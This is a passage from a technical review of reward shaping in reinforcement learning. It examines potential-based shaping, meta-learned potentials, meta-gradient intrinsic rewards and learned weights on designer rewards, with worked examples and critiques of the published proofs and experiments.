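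A corridor of five cells illustrates this. The goal is the rightmost cell, and entering it earns 1 and ends the episode. The other four cells, from left to right, have optimal values of 0.729, 0.81, 0.9 and 1 when γ is 0.9. A step right from the centre has a shaped reward of 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 = 0, while a step left has 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.9 = −0.171. The final step into the goal has 1 + 0 − 1 = 0.

Zou and colleagues conclude that V* is optimal for credit assignment (working out which actions caused a later success or failure) and learning efficiency. Their proof supports the claim about credit assignment fairly well, but it covers only the average reward for a single step and does not compare how long learners take under different potentials.

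An agent observes individual rewards and has to estimate their averages. Suppose one action is equally likely to earn 10 or 0, another always earns 4, and the episode then ends. The value of the state is 5, so the first action's shaped reward is 5 or −5 and the second's is always −1. If the first action earns 0 when the agent first tries it, it looks worse than the second, even though its average reward is higher. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that their result holds only on average, and they use batches of data to approximate that average.

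The learner's starting values matter too. In the binary tree discussed earlier, the potential equalled V* in every state except the root, yet an ε-greedy learner whose Q-values started at −1 still needed exponentially many episodes. V* can also increase the noise in a Monte Carlo policy gradient early in training, as Gupta and colleagues warned. Other potentials can make the best action just as easy to identify. In the corridor, half of V* would also give the correct action the highest immediate reward in every cell. V* is an excellent target for a learner that can compare average immediate rewards, but the proof does not establish that it is the best potential for learners in general.

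A more practical difficulty is that computing V* usually means solving the task, yet V* has remained the standard target. Juliani, Li and Bareinboim (2026), in *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping*, also start from V*, but estimate an upper bound on it from recorded behaviour. The recordings may come from an agent with better sensors, whose choices depended on information that the learner will not have. The paper's equation therefore weights the recorded outcome of an action by how often the recorded agent chose it, and gives the remaining weight to the best possible outcome.

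Q-learning benefits when Φ is an upper bound on V*, because no state in the shaped task then has an optimal value above zero, which makes a table of zeros optimistic. Juliani and colleagues used a different learner, soft actor-critic, and had to approximate their equation for continuous control, which weakens the guarantee that the result is an upper bound. In tests on simulated robots with missing sensor readings, their shaping consistently outperformed both no shaping and potentials learned by standard methods.

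### Learning the potential from many tasks

Zou and colleagues instead assume access to many tasks from the same distribution. The tasks must share a state space, but their actions, dynamics and rewards may differ. Ideally, one would choose the potential that minimizes

average over tasks of [Φ(s) − V*ᵢ(s)]²,

where V*ᵢ is the optimal value function of task i. Since these functions are unknown, the method learns Q-values and obtains the potential from them.

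It does this with a dueling network, which has two outputs, or heads. The value head gives one number V(s) for the state, and the advantage head gives a number A(s, a) for each action. The network combines them as

Q(s, a) = V(s) + A(s, a) − max A(s, a′).

Subtracting the maximum determines how the Q-values are split between the two heads. If two actions have Q-values of 5 and 4, V must be 5, whereas without the subtraction it could be 3 with advantages of 2 and 1. V(s) is therefore the largest Q-value in the state, and if the Q-values become optimal, it equals V*(s). The value head then serves as the potential.

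Training repeats three steps, starting from a network with weights θ:

1. Sample a batch of tasks and collect experience in each, using an ε-greedy policy.
2. For each task i, take one Q-learning gradient step from θ. This gives adapted weights θᵢ.
3. Adjust θ to reduce the average squared difference between the Q-values of the original network and those of the adapted networks.

Each θᵢ depends on θ, so the gradient in the third step passes back through the second. Zou and colleagues took this idea from model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), which looks for starting weights from which a network can learn a new task in a few gradient steps. MAML scores the starting weights by how well the adapted network performs, whereas the third step here scores them by how little the network's Q-values change during adaptation.

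Neither score in this method measures how quickly a learner improves when V shapes its reward, though later methods measure this directly, some over the learner's whole lifetime of training. Leaving this measurement out has two advantages. The outer objective does not become flat when the learner has enough time to solve the task, and the inner loop needs only one gradient step per task, whereas an evolutionary search needs a full training run per candidate. The disadvantage is that the only reason to expect a good potential is the argument that V* is one. A small change during adaptation also does not prove that the values are good. If all Q-values are zero and the sampled experience contains no reward, the Q-learning step changes nothing and the outer loss is zero, even though the network has learned nothing about the tasks.

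### Using the potential on a new task

The simplest option is to freeze the value head and use it to shape the reward on a new task. Any reinforcement learning algorithm can then train on the shaped reward, even if the new task has different actions, because the potential depends only on the state. Zou and colleagues rely on the invariance theorem here but state it without the condition that terminal states have zero potential.

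If the new task has the same actions, the agent can also copy the advantage head and adapt both heads as it learns, alternating between two updates. The first uses Q-learning to train A as the Q-function of the shaped task, with the current V as the potential. The second moves V(s) towards V(s) + max A(s, a). For example, if the true optimal value of a state is 5 but its potential is 3, the best achievable value in the shaped task is 2. Once A reflects this, the second update moves the potential towards 3 + 2 = 5.

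Zou and colleagues argue that this beats ordinary MAML adaptation because the agent benefits from better rewards as well as good starting weights. Their own appendix makes that explanation doubtful. With Q = V + A, the error in the first update is

R + γV(s′) − V(s) + γ max A(s′, a′) − A(s, a) = R + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a),

which is exactly the Q-learning error for the true reward. This is the same cancellation that Wiewiora found for tabular learners. The two methods still differ in which weights each update changes and in the separate update of V, and either could speed up learning. But the shaping itself adds no information to the error.

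The first experiments used CartPole, with a reward of 1 for every step the pole stays within 15 degrees of vertical and a limit of 200 steps. The tasks differed in pole length, sampled uniformly from 0.25 to 5.00, which changed the dynamics. Zou and colleagues trained the network for 500 meta-iterations of 10 sampled tasks each, tested it on 40 new poles, and repeated the experiment with five random seeds. With adaptation, the median agent reached the maximum return of 200 after 4 updates, compared with 8 for MAML.

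Two details weaken this comparison. Both agents started from weights that Zou and colleagues had trained with their own method, so the test compared only the two ways of adapting, not complete meta-learning systems. Also, each update of their method took two gradient steps in the grid experiments. If they counted the same way for CartPole, their 4 updates contained 8 gradient steps.

The tests with a frozen potential give better evidence that shaping helped, because the learners started from random weights and received only the potential from the earlier tasks. A plain DQN with shaping reached 200 on the new poles, while one without shaping did not reach it by the end of the test. Meta-training had used two fixed forces, one to the left and one to the right, but Zou and colleagues then tested an agent that could choose any force in either direction. It learned with DDPG, an actor-critic method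 for continuous actions. The shaped agent again learned much faster, while the unshaped agent's return at first fell below 25. The potential only approximated the new agent's V*, which differs when the agent can choose its force, but it evidently still distinguished safe positions from dangerous ones.

In the remaining experiments, the agent moved through a grid and received a reward of 1 if it reached the goal within 50 steps. Zou and colleagues trained one network on 800 empty maps of 10 × 10 cells, and another on 4,000 maps of 8 × 8 cells in which each cell had a 20% chance of containing an obstacle. On new maps of both kinds, a frozen potential made a DQN learn faster and more steadily, although returns fluctuated more on the maps with obstacles.

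The empty maps are a weak test of generalization. Without obstacles, V* depends only on the positions of the agent and the goal. If the goals were placed uniformly at random, 800 maps would almost certainly have included all 100 possible goal positions. The maps with obstacles are a stronger test because there are far more possible layouts than the 4,000 used in training.

None of these comparisons includes the training on earlier tasks. The CartPole potential required experience from 5,000 sampled tasks, though only a little from each, and the unshaped learner had none of this experience. The extra training may well be worthwhile for someone who expects to train many agents on similar tasks, but it would not be for someone with a single CartPole task.

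### When averaging removes the direction

Under the ideal objective, one potential must be close to V* in every task. Where the optimal values differ between tasks, the best choice is their mean, which can be useless even if each V* is an excellent potential for its own task.

Suppose the goal in the five-cell corridor is equally likely to be at either end, and the state records only the agent's position. The optimal values in the middle three cells are as follows.

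| Task | Left of centre | Centre | Right of centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal at the right-hand end | 0.810 | 0.900 | 1.000 |
| Goal at the left-hand end | 1.000 | 0.900 | 0.810 |
| Mean | 0.905 | 0.900 | 0.905 |

With the mean as the potential, a step from the centre in either direction has a shaped reward of 0.9 × 0.905 − 0.9 = −0.0855, so an agent starting there gets no indication of where to go. More training tasks or a larger network would not help, since 0.905, 0.900 and 0.905 are the correct averages. Adapting the potential to the new task could help, but only after the agent has learned where the goal is.

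The problem disappears if the state also includes which end the goal is at. The centre of the corridor with the goal on the right is then a different state from the centre with the goal on the left. Each has its own value, so the network no longer averages the two, and a step towards the goal again has a shaped reward of zero.

The grid experiments of Zou and colleagues work this way. The network's input is four maps, showing the start, the goal, the agent's position and the obstacles, so each layout has its own states and V* is a single function over all of them. Generalizing from the training layouts to new ones is still difficult, but the same input never has conflicting values.

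In CartPole, the four-number state does not include the pole's length, so the network has to average across pole lengths. The average seems to work because largely the same states are good in each task. An upright, slow-moving pole is less likely to fall than a tilted, fast-moving one, whatever its length. A shared potential can therefore help when the task can be identified from the state or when the ranking of states is similar across tasks.

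### Sharing a potential between environments

*HMRL* (Hua, Wang and colleagues, 2020) extended the idea to environments with different observations. In one experiment, an agent had to reach a red box at the end of a hallway. It saw the scene from its own position in one environment and from above in the other. A potential trained on the raw images would have had to learn each view separately.

Hua and colleagues therefore defined a common "meta-state" and made the potential a function of it. For the hallway, the meta-state contained the coordinates of the agent and the box, so it showed where the goal was and avoided the averaging problem. For a set of mazes, it was a small map rescaled according to the size of each maze. A person chose these representations using knowledge of the environments, and much of the transfer's success probably depends on that choice. The agents learned less well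 when the potential was applied directly to each environment's own states.

HMRL's ideal potential for a meta-state is the average V* of all the states that share it, across all tasks. In practice, Hua and colleagues use the average return observed during training, which depends on the current policy and so can be far below V* early on. Their formula also computes this return from the shaped reward. With a terminal potential of zero, the shaped return equals the true return minus Φ, so fitting settles where Φ = V − Φ, which gives Φ = V/2, where V is the policy's true value. This differs from the target they describe, but it may do little damage because V/2 ranks the states in the same order as V.

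Hua and colleagues claim that their shaping preserves the optimal policy on any new task with the same meta-state space. Defining the potential over meta-states is compatible with this claim, since the meta-state depends only on the original state and fixed features of the task. But their proof sums the shaping rewards over a finite episode and drops the potential of the last state. The claim therefore holds only if that potential is zero, which the theorem does not require.

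The omitted term could be large. Episodes last at most 80 steps in the hallway and 150 in the mazes. With γ = 0.99, about 45% of the last state's potential would remain after 80 steps and 22% after 150. Since the learned potential is generally higher near the target, the error would often favour states that are good anyway, but it could also reward an agent for running out of time close to the box.

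Hua and colleagues tested transfer on a new hallway map. In one setting, they also changed the available actions from moving in four directions to turning and moving forwards or backwards. HMRL learned faster than MAML and two other meta-learning methods, and all four learned faster than PPO trained from scratch. However, the potential learned in training peaked in the wrong place on the new map, at what Hua and colleagues call a misleading point. The agent's routes bent towards this point in the first-person environment but not in the one seen from above.

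Fine-tuning on the new map removed the false peak, and the first-person agent then took a more direct route. Fine-tuning also changed the policy, so the experiment does not establish that the false peak caused the detours. It does show that a potential learned successfully on its training tasks can peak in the wrong place on a new one. Updating the potential during training can correct such an error, but the shaping is then no longer fixed, so the guarantee needs extra conditions, especially if the learner reuses old data.

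### Meta-learned shaping for language models

*Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chu, 2026) applies the same idea to language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a reward model learns from people's choices between pairs of responses, and the language model then trains to produce responses that score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour. The reward model's score serves as the true reward, although it only estimates what people prefer.

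Chu's method, MeRLa, adds a learned term to this score:

shaped score = reward model's score + 0.3 × Φ(x, y),

where x is the prompt and y the complete response. Chu writes the whole shaping term as Φ, so it is not a potential in the usual sense. A small network computes it from numerical representations of the prompt and response, taken from a frozen copy of the original language model. The network trains on 64 sets of tasks, mainly by learning to make the preferred response in each pair score higher than the rejected one. Chu then freezes it and trains the language model on the shaped score.

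Chu describes this as bilevel optimization with language model training as the inner loop, but the published algorithm has no such loop. It trains the shaping network on existing pairs of responses, without measuring how a language model learns from the resulting reward. The main training loss is the standard reward-model loss, so the network in effect learns a correction to the first reward model.

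Chu nonetheless claims that the shaping preserves the optimal policy. The argument introduces a potential φ for each partial response and writes the shaping term as a sum over tokens, the small units of text that the model produces one at a time:

Φ(x, y) = Σ [γφ(x, first t tokens) − φ(x, first t − 1 tokens)].

MeRLa's network can assign any number to a prompt and response. A penalty during training encourages it to stay close to a function of the form above but does not enforce that form. Chu acknowledges that the guarantee is exact only if this penalty reaches zero. The penalty was 0.0034 at the end of training, which Chu takes as evidence that any change in the ranking of policies is negligible.

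Even a penalty of exactly zero would not give policy invariance. With γ = 1, the sum telescopes to

Φ(x, y) = φ(x, y) − φ(x, no tokens).

The second term depends only on the prompt, but the first depends on the complete response, which the language model chooses. Chu's proof is correct that the total depends only on the initial and final states, but it then treats the total as independent of the policy. This repeats the terminal-state error in a setting where the final state is the entire output. A discount below 1 does not fix this error, because the sum then also includes the potentials of the partial responses.

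Suppose the reward model gives one response 1.0 and another 0.8, and Φ gives them 0 and 1. Their shaped scores are 1.0 and 1.1, so the second response now scores higher. These values of Φ still fit Chu's formula exactly if φ is 1 for the complete second response and 0 for the complete first response, all partial responses and the bare prompt. Any scoring function can be written this way, so if φ can be any function of the text, the penalty can reach zero without restricting what the network rewards.

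Setting φ to zero for every complete response would restore the guarantee. With γ = 1, the shaping term would then be −φ(x, no tokens), which is the same number for all responses to a prompt. But this term would have no effect in Chu's main experiments, which used group relative policy optimization (GRPO) to compare each response's score with the average for a group of eight responses to the same prompt. Adding the same number to all eight scores leaves every comparison unchanged.

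Chu trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model, using GRPO with and without MeRLa. On the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark, a GPT-4 judge preferred the model's answers 84.3% of the time with GRPO alone and 90.8% with MeRLa added, after a correction for length. Accuracy on a set of mathematics problems rose from 44.5% to 53.4%. A genuine potential would have changed nothing under GRPO, so these gains must come from changes in which responses the shaped score favours.

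Better preference data, or better use of it, would explain the gains more simply than faster learning of an unchanged task. Chu also tested MeRLa with stronger base rewards, and the results fit this explanation. MeRLa raised the win rate by 6.5 points with the ordinary reward model, 4.2 points with one that scored individual reasoning steps, and 3.5 points with a combination of five models for different qualities. A correction adds less when the original score has fewer errors, although a high starting score also leaves less room for any improvement.

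## Rewards learned by differentiating through the learner

A shaper that can add any reward, rather than only tune a potential, can reward useful habits that the true reward ignores, without having to cancel the added reward later. MeRLa had this freedom despite its claimed guarantee, but other methods give up the potential form deliberately. Without that form, only the outer objective ties the learned reward to the task.

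### The optimal reward problem

In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) drew on evolution to ask which reward a learning agent should have if a separate fitness function measures its success. Natural selection favours animals that reproduce, but animals learn from more immediate rewards, such as food or the pleasure of exploring.

Their definition starts with a particular learning agent, a set of rewards it could train on and a distribution of environments. If the agent trains on reward r in environment e, its lifetime produces a history h(r, e), and the fitness function f gives that history a score. The optimal reward is

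r* = the r that maximizes the average of f(h(r, e)) over the environments.

The optimal reward problem is to find the reward function that leads an agent to the highest fitness. The best reward depends on the agent as well as the task. If fitness is the true return, an agent that could find an optimal policy immediately would gain nothing from replacing the true reward, but one that learns slowly or explores badly might do better with a different reward.

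In one experiment, a Q-learning agent lived for 75,000 steps in a grid of four small rooms, with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rose by 1 for each step it was not hungry. Drinking did not directly raise fitness, but the agent could not eat while thirsty. After a drink, it had a 10% chance of becoming thirsty again at each step. The food and water locations changed from one lifetime to the next.

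Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 rewards, each assigning a number to every combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. They also chose the best learning rate and exploration rate for each reward. The best reward was −0.05 when the agent was hungry and thirsty, −0.01 when it was only hungry, 1.0 when it was only thirsty, and 0.5 when it was neither.

Many reward functions beat the best one based on fitness alone, and all of them penalized a hungry agent for being thirsty. With the best penalty, 0.04, a hungry agent received −0.05 when thirsty and −0.01 when not. Only a narrow range of penalties worked well, because an agent penalized too heavily drank often and ate little. A potential could also have rewarded drinking, but the agent would have lost that reward whenever it became thirsty again.

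Rewards that were positive after eating and zero otherwise did very badly. Singh and colleagues suspect this was because these rewards were never negative. The Q-values started near zero, so a small penalty for hunger made untried actions look better than familiar ones. Whether some potentials work depends on the same optimism.

Sorg, Singh and Lewis generalized the explanation in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, arguing that a well-designed internal reward can make up for an agent's limitations. Searching every candidate reward quickly becomes impractical, so Sorg, Lewis and Singh (2010), in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, adjusted the reward by gradient ascent during the agent's lifetime, with formal convergence guarantees. Their method was for agents that plan by looking ahead in a model of the environment. Such an agent's choices are a differentiable function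 of the reward, so the shaper can calculate how changing the reward would affect them.

### The one-step meta-gradient

Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018), in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, extended this approach to agents that learn. They observed that a policy gradient update is also a differentiable function of the reward.

Let θ be the policy's parameters and J(θ) its expected true return. A network with parameters x computes an added reward Fₓ(s, a). The learner collects some experience and updates its policy on the shaped reward:

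θ′ = θ + α Σ ψₜ [Gₜ + c Bₜ(x)].

Here α is the step size, ψₜ is the gradient of the log-probability of the action at step t, Gₜ is the true return from that step onwards, and c is the weight of the added reward. Bₜ(x) is the discounted sum of added rewards from step t:

Bₜ(x) = Fₓ(sₜ, aₜ) + γFₓ(sₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁) + …

The shaper then asks how the true return of the new policy would change if x changed. Since x affects J only through θ′, the chain rule gives

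dJ(θ′)/dx = dJ(θ′)/dθ′ × dθ′/dx.

The first factor is the ordinary policy gradient for the true reward, measured at θ′. For the second, only Bₜ in the learner's update contains x, so

dθ′/dx = αc Σ ψₜ dBₜ(x)/dx.

The shaper moves x a little in the direction of the product, and the cycle repeats. The learner improves its shaped return, while the shaper improves the learner's true return. The calculation treats the starting parameters θ as fixed, even though earlier values of x helped produce them.

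The earlier example of a state with two equally likely actions, worth 3 and 1, shows what the shaper learns. Suppose it adds F₁ to the better action's reward and F₂ to the other's, with c = 1. Since ψ is +½ for the better action and −½ for the other, the average change in the policy's single parameter is

α(2 + F₁ − F₂)/4.

Raising F₁ by 1 moves θ′ up by α/4, and raising F₂ by 1 moves it down by the same amount. For a small step, the true return rises by ½ for each unit of θ′. The meta-gradient is therefore α/8 for F₁ and −α/8 for F₂, so the shaper rewards the better action and penalizes the worse one. A potential would change both rewards by the same amount, so their effects on θ′ would cancel.

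The meta-gradient keeps increasing F₁, however large it already is, until the policy always chooses the better action, so no finite reward is best in this example. In practice, Zheng and colleagues limit the network's output to between −1 and 1.

Measuring the true return at θ′ strictly requires new episodes with the updated policy. To avoid collecting them, these methods reuse the old episodes and weight each action by its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. This corrects for the change in policy, but not for the fact that the same episodes produced θ′. If an action happened to have an unusually high return, the learner makes it more likely, and the shaper is then updated as if the same lucky return showed that the change was good. Larger batches reduce this error.

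### Tests on Atari games and simulated robots

The first tests used 15 Atari games and A2C, an actor-critic method. Each agent trained for 50 million steps, with five runs per game. A2C with the learned reward scored higher than plain A2C on all 15 games, by more than 10% on nine of them after adjusting for human scores. On 13 games, it also beat A2C with a small constant bonus for staying alive.

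The new method's wins over plain A2C on all 15 games are weaker evidence for the learned reward than they seem, because Zheng and colleagues reported the best of 24 settings of the new method on each game but ran plain A2C with one standard setting. If the learned reward had made no difference and all the results were equally noisy, the best of the 24 would still have beaten plain A2C about 96% of the time, or on about 14 of the 15 games. The larger gains are harder to explain this way.

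Tests on five simulated robots avoided this problem. Zheng and colleagues used PPO with the same settings for every robot, and made the task harder by delivering the accumulated true reward only once every 20 steps. Over ten runs of a million steps each, the learned reward significantly improved performance on four robots and reduced it on the fifth, the four-legged Ant. The learned reward also beat a constant bonus on four robots and roughly matched it on the other, even though they tuned the bonus separately for each robot.

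They then removed the true reward from the policy's training, so the policy learned only from Fₓ while the shaper still used the true reward. Performance was similar to that with the combined reward on three of the five robots, worse on Hopper and better on HalfCheetah. The learned reward evidently contained enough information for a robot to learn to run, and all of that information had come through the outer objective.

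That objective, the true return just after an update, measures the learned reward's effect on the current policy but does not guarantee that the shaped task has the same optimal policies as the original. Bahrpeyma found no method in his survey that both selects an added reward by measured return and preserves the optimal policies exactly. He presents this as a pattern in the methods he reviewed, not as proof that the two properties are incompatible.

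### The cost of looking only a few updates ahead

A one-step meta-gradient ignores everything after the next update. It favours rewards that raise the true return soon, even if other rewards would raise it more over the whole of training. This short-horizon bias particularly affects exploration, which often lowers the return at first.

*What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (Zheng, Oh and colleagues, 2020) introduces a small environment called Random ABC. A room contains three objects, A, B and C, and touching one ends the episode. At the start of each agent's 50-episode lifetime, the environment draws a reward for A between −1 and 1, for B between −0.5 and 0, and for C between 0 and 0.5. These rewards stay fixed until the lifetime ends.

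On average, C is worth 0.25 and A is worth 0, so an agent with a single episode should choose C. An agent with many episodes should try both and return to the better one, which is worth about 0.396 on average. The next table compares the two strategies by average total reward, without discounting.

| Episodes counted | Always choose C | Try A, then C, then repeat the better one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
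| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.04 |
| 50 | 12.50 | 19.25 |

An outer objective that covers three episodes or fewer would train the shaper to discourage the first visit to A, although that visit greatly increases total reward over the full lifetime.

Differentiating through more updates is the obvious remedy, though it requires storing each update and working back through all of them, and a lifetime can contain thousands. Other ways to calculate the derivative, including implicit gradients, appear mainly in work on shaping rewards that a designer supplies.

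### Scoring a reward over a whole lifetime

Zheng and colleagues changed the outer objective to the true return over the agent's entire lifetime:

U(x) = average of [r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵀ⁻¹r_T],

where T is the number of steps in the lifetime and the average covers different tasks and different random initial policies. Every lifetime starts with a new, untrained policy, so only the learned reward carries knowledge from one lifetime to the next.

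The policy trains only on rewards produced by a recurrent network. This network keeps a memory of the agent's whole history, including true rewards and the ends of episodes. The learned reward can therefore change from one episode to the next, depending on what the agent has already found.

They derive the gradient of this objective as

dU/dx = average of Lₜ ψₜ dθₜ/dx,

where Lₜ is the true return from step t to the end of the lifetime. Calculating it exactly would still require working back through every update, so they cut the derivative off after five. To account for later rewards, they train a second recurrent network, the lifetime value function, to estimate the true return that remains in the lifetime. Lₜ then becomes the observed rewards over a short period plus this estimate, just as an ordinary critic replaces the rest of an episode's return.

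This is only a partial correction, as they acknowledge. If an action reveals where the reward is, the lifetime value function can credit that action for the benefit in later episodes. But the derivative ignores how a learned reward affects the policy's parameters more than five updates later. In an environment called Empty Rooms, five updates covered 40 steps of a lifetime that could last 20,000.

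The lifetime return worked better as an objective than the episode return in three of the four environments. The exception was Empty Rooms, where an episode ends when the agent finds a hidden goal. Exploration there can lead to reward within the same episode, which probably explains why the longer objective mattered less. The comparison supports counting returns from later episodes, but it does not measure how much accuracy is lost by stopping the derivative after five updates.

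### What the learned rewards captured

In Empty Rooms, the goal stayed in one place throughout a lifetime but moved between lifetimes. The learned reward led the agent to places it had not yet visited until it found the goal, then rewarded it for going straight back there. Two standard exploration bonuses, one based on how rarely the agent had visited a state and the other on prediction errors, kept drawing the agent elsewhere even after it had found the goal.

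In Random ABC, the learned reward first led the agent to A, then to C, and from the third episode on to whichever was better. In one example, A was worth 0.2 and C was worth 0.1. The learned reward still favoured C in the second episode, so an agent that maximized it would pass over A, the better object under the true reward. Potential-based shaping rules out this change in the optimal policy, but here the change was a sensible way to learn what C was worth.

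A third environment, Key-Box, added a key that the agent had to collect before it could open any of three boxes. Everything moved between episodes, so there were more than three billion possible states. Agents trained on the true reward never learned to open a box, whereas the learned reward led to nearly optimal exploration.

In one version of the ABC environment, A and C swapped rewards every 250 episodes. A few episodes before each swap, the learned reward began to penalize the agent for choosing the object that was still best. This made the policy less certain of its choice and helped it adapt once the rewards changed. Optimizing the reward for only the next update would not favor this penalty, because its immediate effect is to lower the true return. The penalty may have started so late because the derivative was limited to five updates. These covered 20 steps in this environment, enough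 for several short episodes.

The agents with learned rewards benefited from extensive earlier training. For Random ABC, training the shaper took 200,000 updates, each using about 20 steps from each of 64 parallel lifetimes, or roughly 250 million steps. A test lifetime lasted at most 500 steps. The agents with standard rewards had no access to earlier lifetimes, so the comparison shows what a learned reward can store, but it doesn't show that learning one is an efficient way to solve a single task.

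### Transfer to other learners and changed controls

A learned policy is often a faster way to reuse the same experience than a learned reward. Zheng and colleagues compared their learned reward with RL², which trains a recurrent policy to adapt over a whole lifetime. RL² performed better overall because its policy could already move around, whereas an agent with the learned reward started from a random policy. The two eventually reached similar performance, and the learned reward outperformed MAML.

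Zheng and colleagues reversed the controls in Random ABC, so that left became right and up became down. They also tested agents with four additional diagonal moves. New agents could learn from the learned reward in both cases, but the policies from RL² and MAML did badly with reversed controls because they relied on the original meaning of each action.

The reward also worked for Q-learning agents, although it was trained only with actor-critic agents. Zheng and colleagues say this is because it depended on changes in the agent's situation rather than on particular actions. For example, a reward for reaching an unexplored room remains useful if a different action now leads there. Their 2018 reward would probably transfer less well to new controls, because its network assigned a separate reward to each action.

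### Adding an exploration bonus

A meta-gradient also fails if the learner has not yet found any true reward. If every return in a batch is zero, the estimated policy gradient for the true reward is zero as well, and so is its product with dθ′/dx. The learned reward then stays as it was, even if the learner urgently needs guidance. Devidze (2024), in *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, addressed this problem with a method called ExploRS, which trains the learner on

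true reward + Fₓ(s, a) + b/√N(s).

N(s) is roughly the number of times the agent has visited s or similar states, and b sets the strength of the bonus. The bonus for a state shrinks as the agent returns to it. The outer objective for Fₓ is still the learner's true return.

Devidze also wanted the method to work with learners that do not use policy gradients. The solution was to calculate the derivative for a simple substitute, a policy stored in a table that takes one gradient step and considers only immediate rewards. The resulting update changes x in proportion to

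π(a|s) × [G − V(s)] × d/dx [Fₓ(s, a) − average of Fₓ(s, ·)],

where G is the observed true return, V(s) is a critic's estimate of it, and the average is over the policy's choice of action. This requires only episodes from the learner and its action probabilities, with no access to how it learns. The learner can therefore use Q-learning, though the derivative describes the substitute and not the learner itself.

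The formula shows that, with a short look-ahead, the shaper raises the added reward for an action that did better than expected, relative to the other actions in that state. Any part of Fₓ that depends only on the state cancels in the last bracket. The shaper therefore learns which actions have recently worked, and it has no separate incentive to reward an action that has not yet led to good results.

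Devidze compared the two components on a chain of states where only the right-hand end had a reward. For an idealized learner, with 20 states to the right of the start and 40 to the left, the theorem gives these numbers of steps to learn an optimal policy:

| Added reward | Steps needed |
|---|---|
| None | At least 524,288 on average |
| Learned reward only | At least 524,288 on average |
| Exploration bonus only | 1,240 |
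| Both | At most 62 |

Without the bonus, the learned reward has no effect until the agent first reaches the goal by chance. With the bonus, the agent soon reaches the goal, and the learned reward then immediately makes the successful route attractive. These figures are a poor guide to ordinary training because the theorem relies on simplifications, but they show why the two components work well together.

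In the experiments, Devidze also placed a distracting reward of 0.01 in the left part of the chain, compared with 1 for the goal on the right. An agent moving at random would reach the goal within the 40-step limit in only about one episode in 1,500. The full method outperformed its competitors with and without the distraction, using either Q-learning or REINFORCE. With the distraction, three methods that learned a reward without an exploration bonus could fail or settle on a worse policy.

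In another task, the agent had to choose the right key from ten before going to a goal. Reaching the goal without that key earned a reward of 0.01. The same three methods did worse than no shaping, probably because they strengthened the agent's preference for this small reward before it had found the large one. One of the three was Devidze's adaptation of the 2018 method by Zheng and colleagues, so the experiment did not directly test the original algorithm.

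The exploration bonus helps by giving the shaper better experience to learn from, not by extending the derivative's lookahead. Devidze tested only small navigation tasks, and it is unclear whether visit counts would provide equally useful guidance in a much larger environment.

### Scoring candidates without a derivative

A shaper can avoid differentiating through the learner by training a policy with each candidate reward and comparing the results. *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* does this with a method called GERS. The learner trains in one environment, and the outer objective is the policy's average true return in 25 others. The shaper receives only these scores, not the agent's states or actions, so it could not calculate an ordinary policy gradient in those environments. GERS is meant for cases such as a security agent that must work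 on a client's private network.

GERS learns one weight for each number that describes the state or action, and adds the weighted sum of these numbers to the true reward. It could, for example, penalize a robot for using a particular motor strongly. Only the score in the other environments determines whether such a penalty is useful, and the learned reward may well lower the true return in the training environment.

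An evolutionary algorithm, CMA-ES, generates 60 sets of weights at a time. PPO trains a policy with each set, GERS scores the policies in the 25 validation environments, and CMA-ES uses their ranking to generate the next 60 sets. To save time, all 60 policies start from the best policy of the previous round and train for only 81,920 steps. The 100 rounds still take about 490 million training steps, compared with 30 million for the ordinary PPO baseline.

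The researchers tested the final policies on simulated robots in 100 new environments. They varied two physical properties, such as mass and friction, between 0.1 and 3 times their normal values. The comparison method, domain randomization, trained directly on all 26 environments that GERS had used for training or validation.

| Robot | PPO in one environment | Domain randomization | GERS |
|---|---|---|---|
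| InvertedPendulum | 527 | 907 | 927 |
| Hopper | 622 | 1,260 | 1,674 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,563 | 4,956 | 3,992 |
| Ant | 2,155 | 2,741 | 2,566 |

GERS had a higher average than PPO on every robot, but none of the differences was statistically significant after correcting for eight comparisons. This is little evidence about whether GERS works, because with five runs per method the smallest possible p-value was 0.0079, above the corrected threshold of 0.00625. The p-value was 0.0079 on InvertedPendulum and Hopper, where all five GERS runs beat all five PPO runs.

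A more serious problem is that the improvement may not come from the learned reward. GERS trained up to 6,000 policies per run and repeatedly kept the one with the best validation score. That selection could improve generalization even if every policy trained on the unchanged true reward. The researchers acknowledge this and propose running the same search with a fixed reward, which would separate the two effects.

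Evolutionary search did not remove short-horizon bias either. The researchers found that CMA-ES failed to converge, which they attribute mainly to short training runs that often ranked the candidate rewards incorrectly. A reward that would help after a million steps may look poor after 81,920. Longer runs would show each reward's eventual effect more accurately, but they would require more compute and could make the policies overfit to the single training environment.

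## Learned weights on a shaping reward that a designer supplies

A designer often knows which behaviour helps in a task but not how much to reward it. In the video game Doom, for example, an agent should pick up items and avoid losing health, but nothing in the game determines how many points each event should earn. A shaper can use the designer's reward and learn only how heavily to weight it. The agent can then learn from the designer's reward before it has found any true reward, when a meta-gradient would still be zero.

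Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards*, developed a method of this kind called BiPaRS. The learner trains on

r(s, a) + z(s, a) f(s, a),

where r is the true reward, f is the designer's hint, and z is a weight that a small neural network computes for each state and action. The weights start at 1, so the learner at first uses the hint exactly as the designer wrote it. A larger weight strengthens the hint, a weight of zero removes it, and a negative weight reverses it. The shaper cannot add anything where f is zero. It can also break policy invariance even if f is a potential difference, because the weighted version usually is not one.

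With x for the parameters of the weight network and J for the expected true return, the two-level problem is

choose x to maximize J(π(x)), where π(x) maximizes the expected return from r + zₓ f.

As with other learned rewards, the designer's shaping reward can raise the true return only if the learner falls short of the optimum. In practice the learner usually does fall short, because BiPaRS alternates between a round of policy training and an update of the shaping weights.

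For the weight update, Hu and colleagues prove that

dJ/dx = average of [d log π(a|s)/dx × Q(s, a)],
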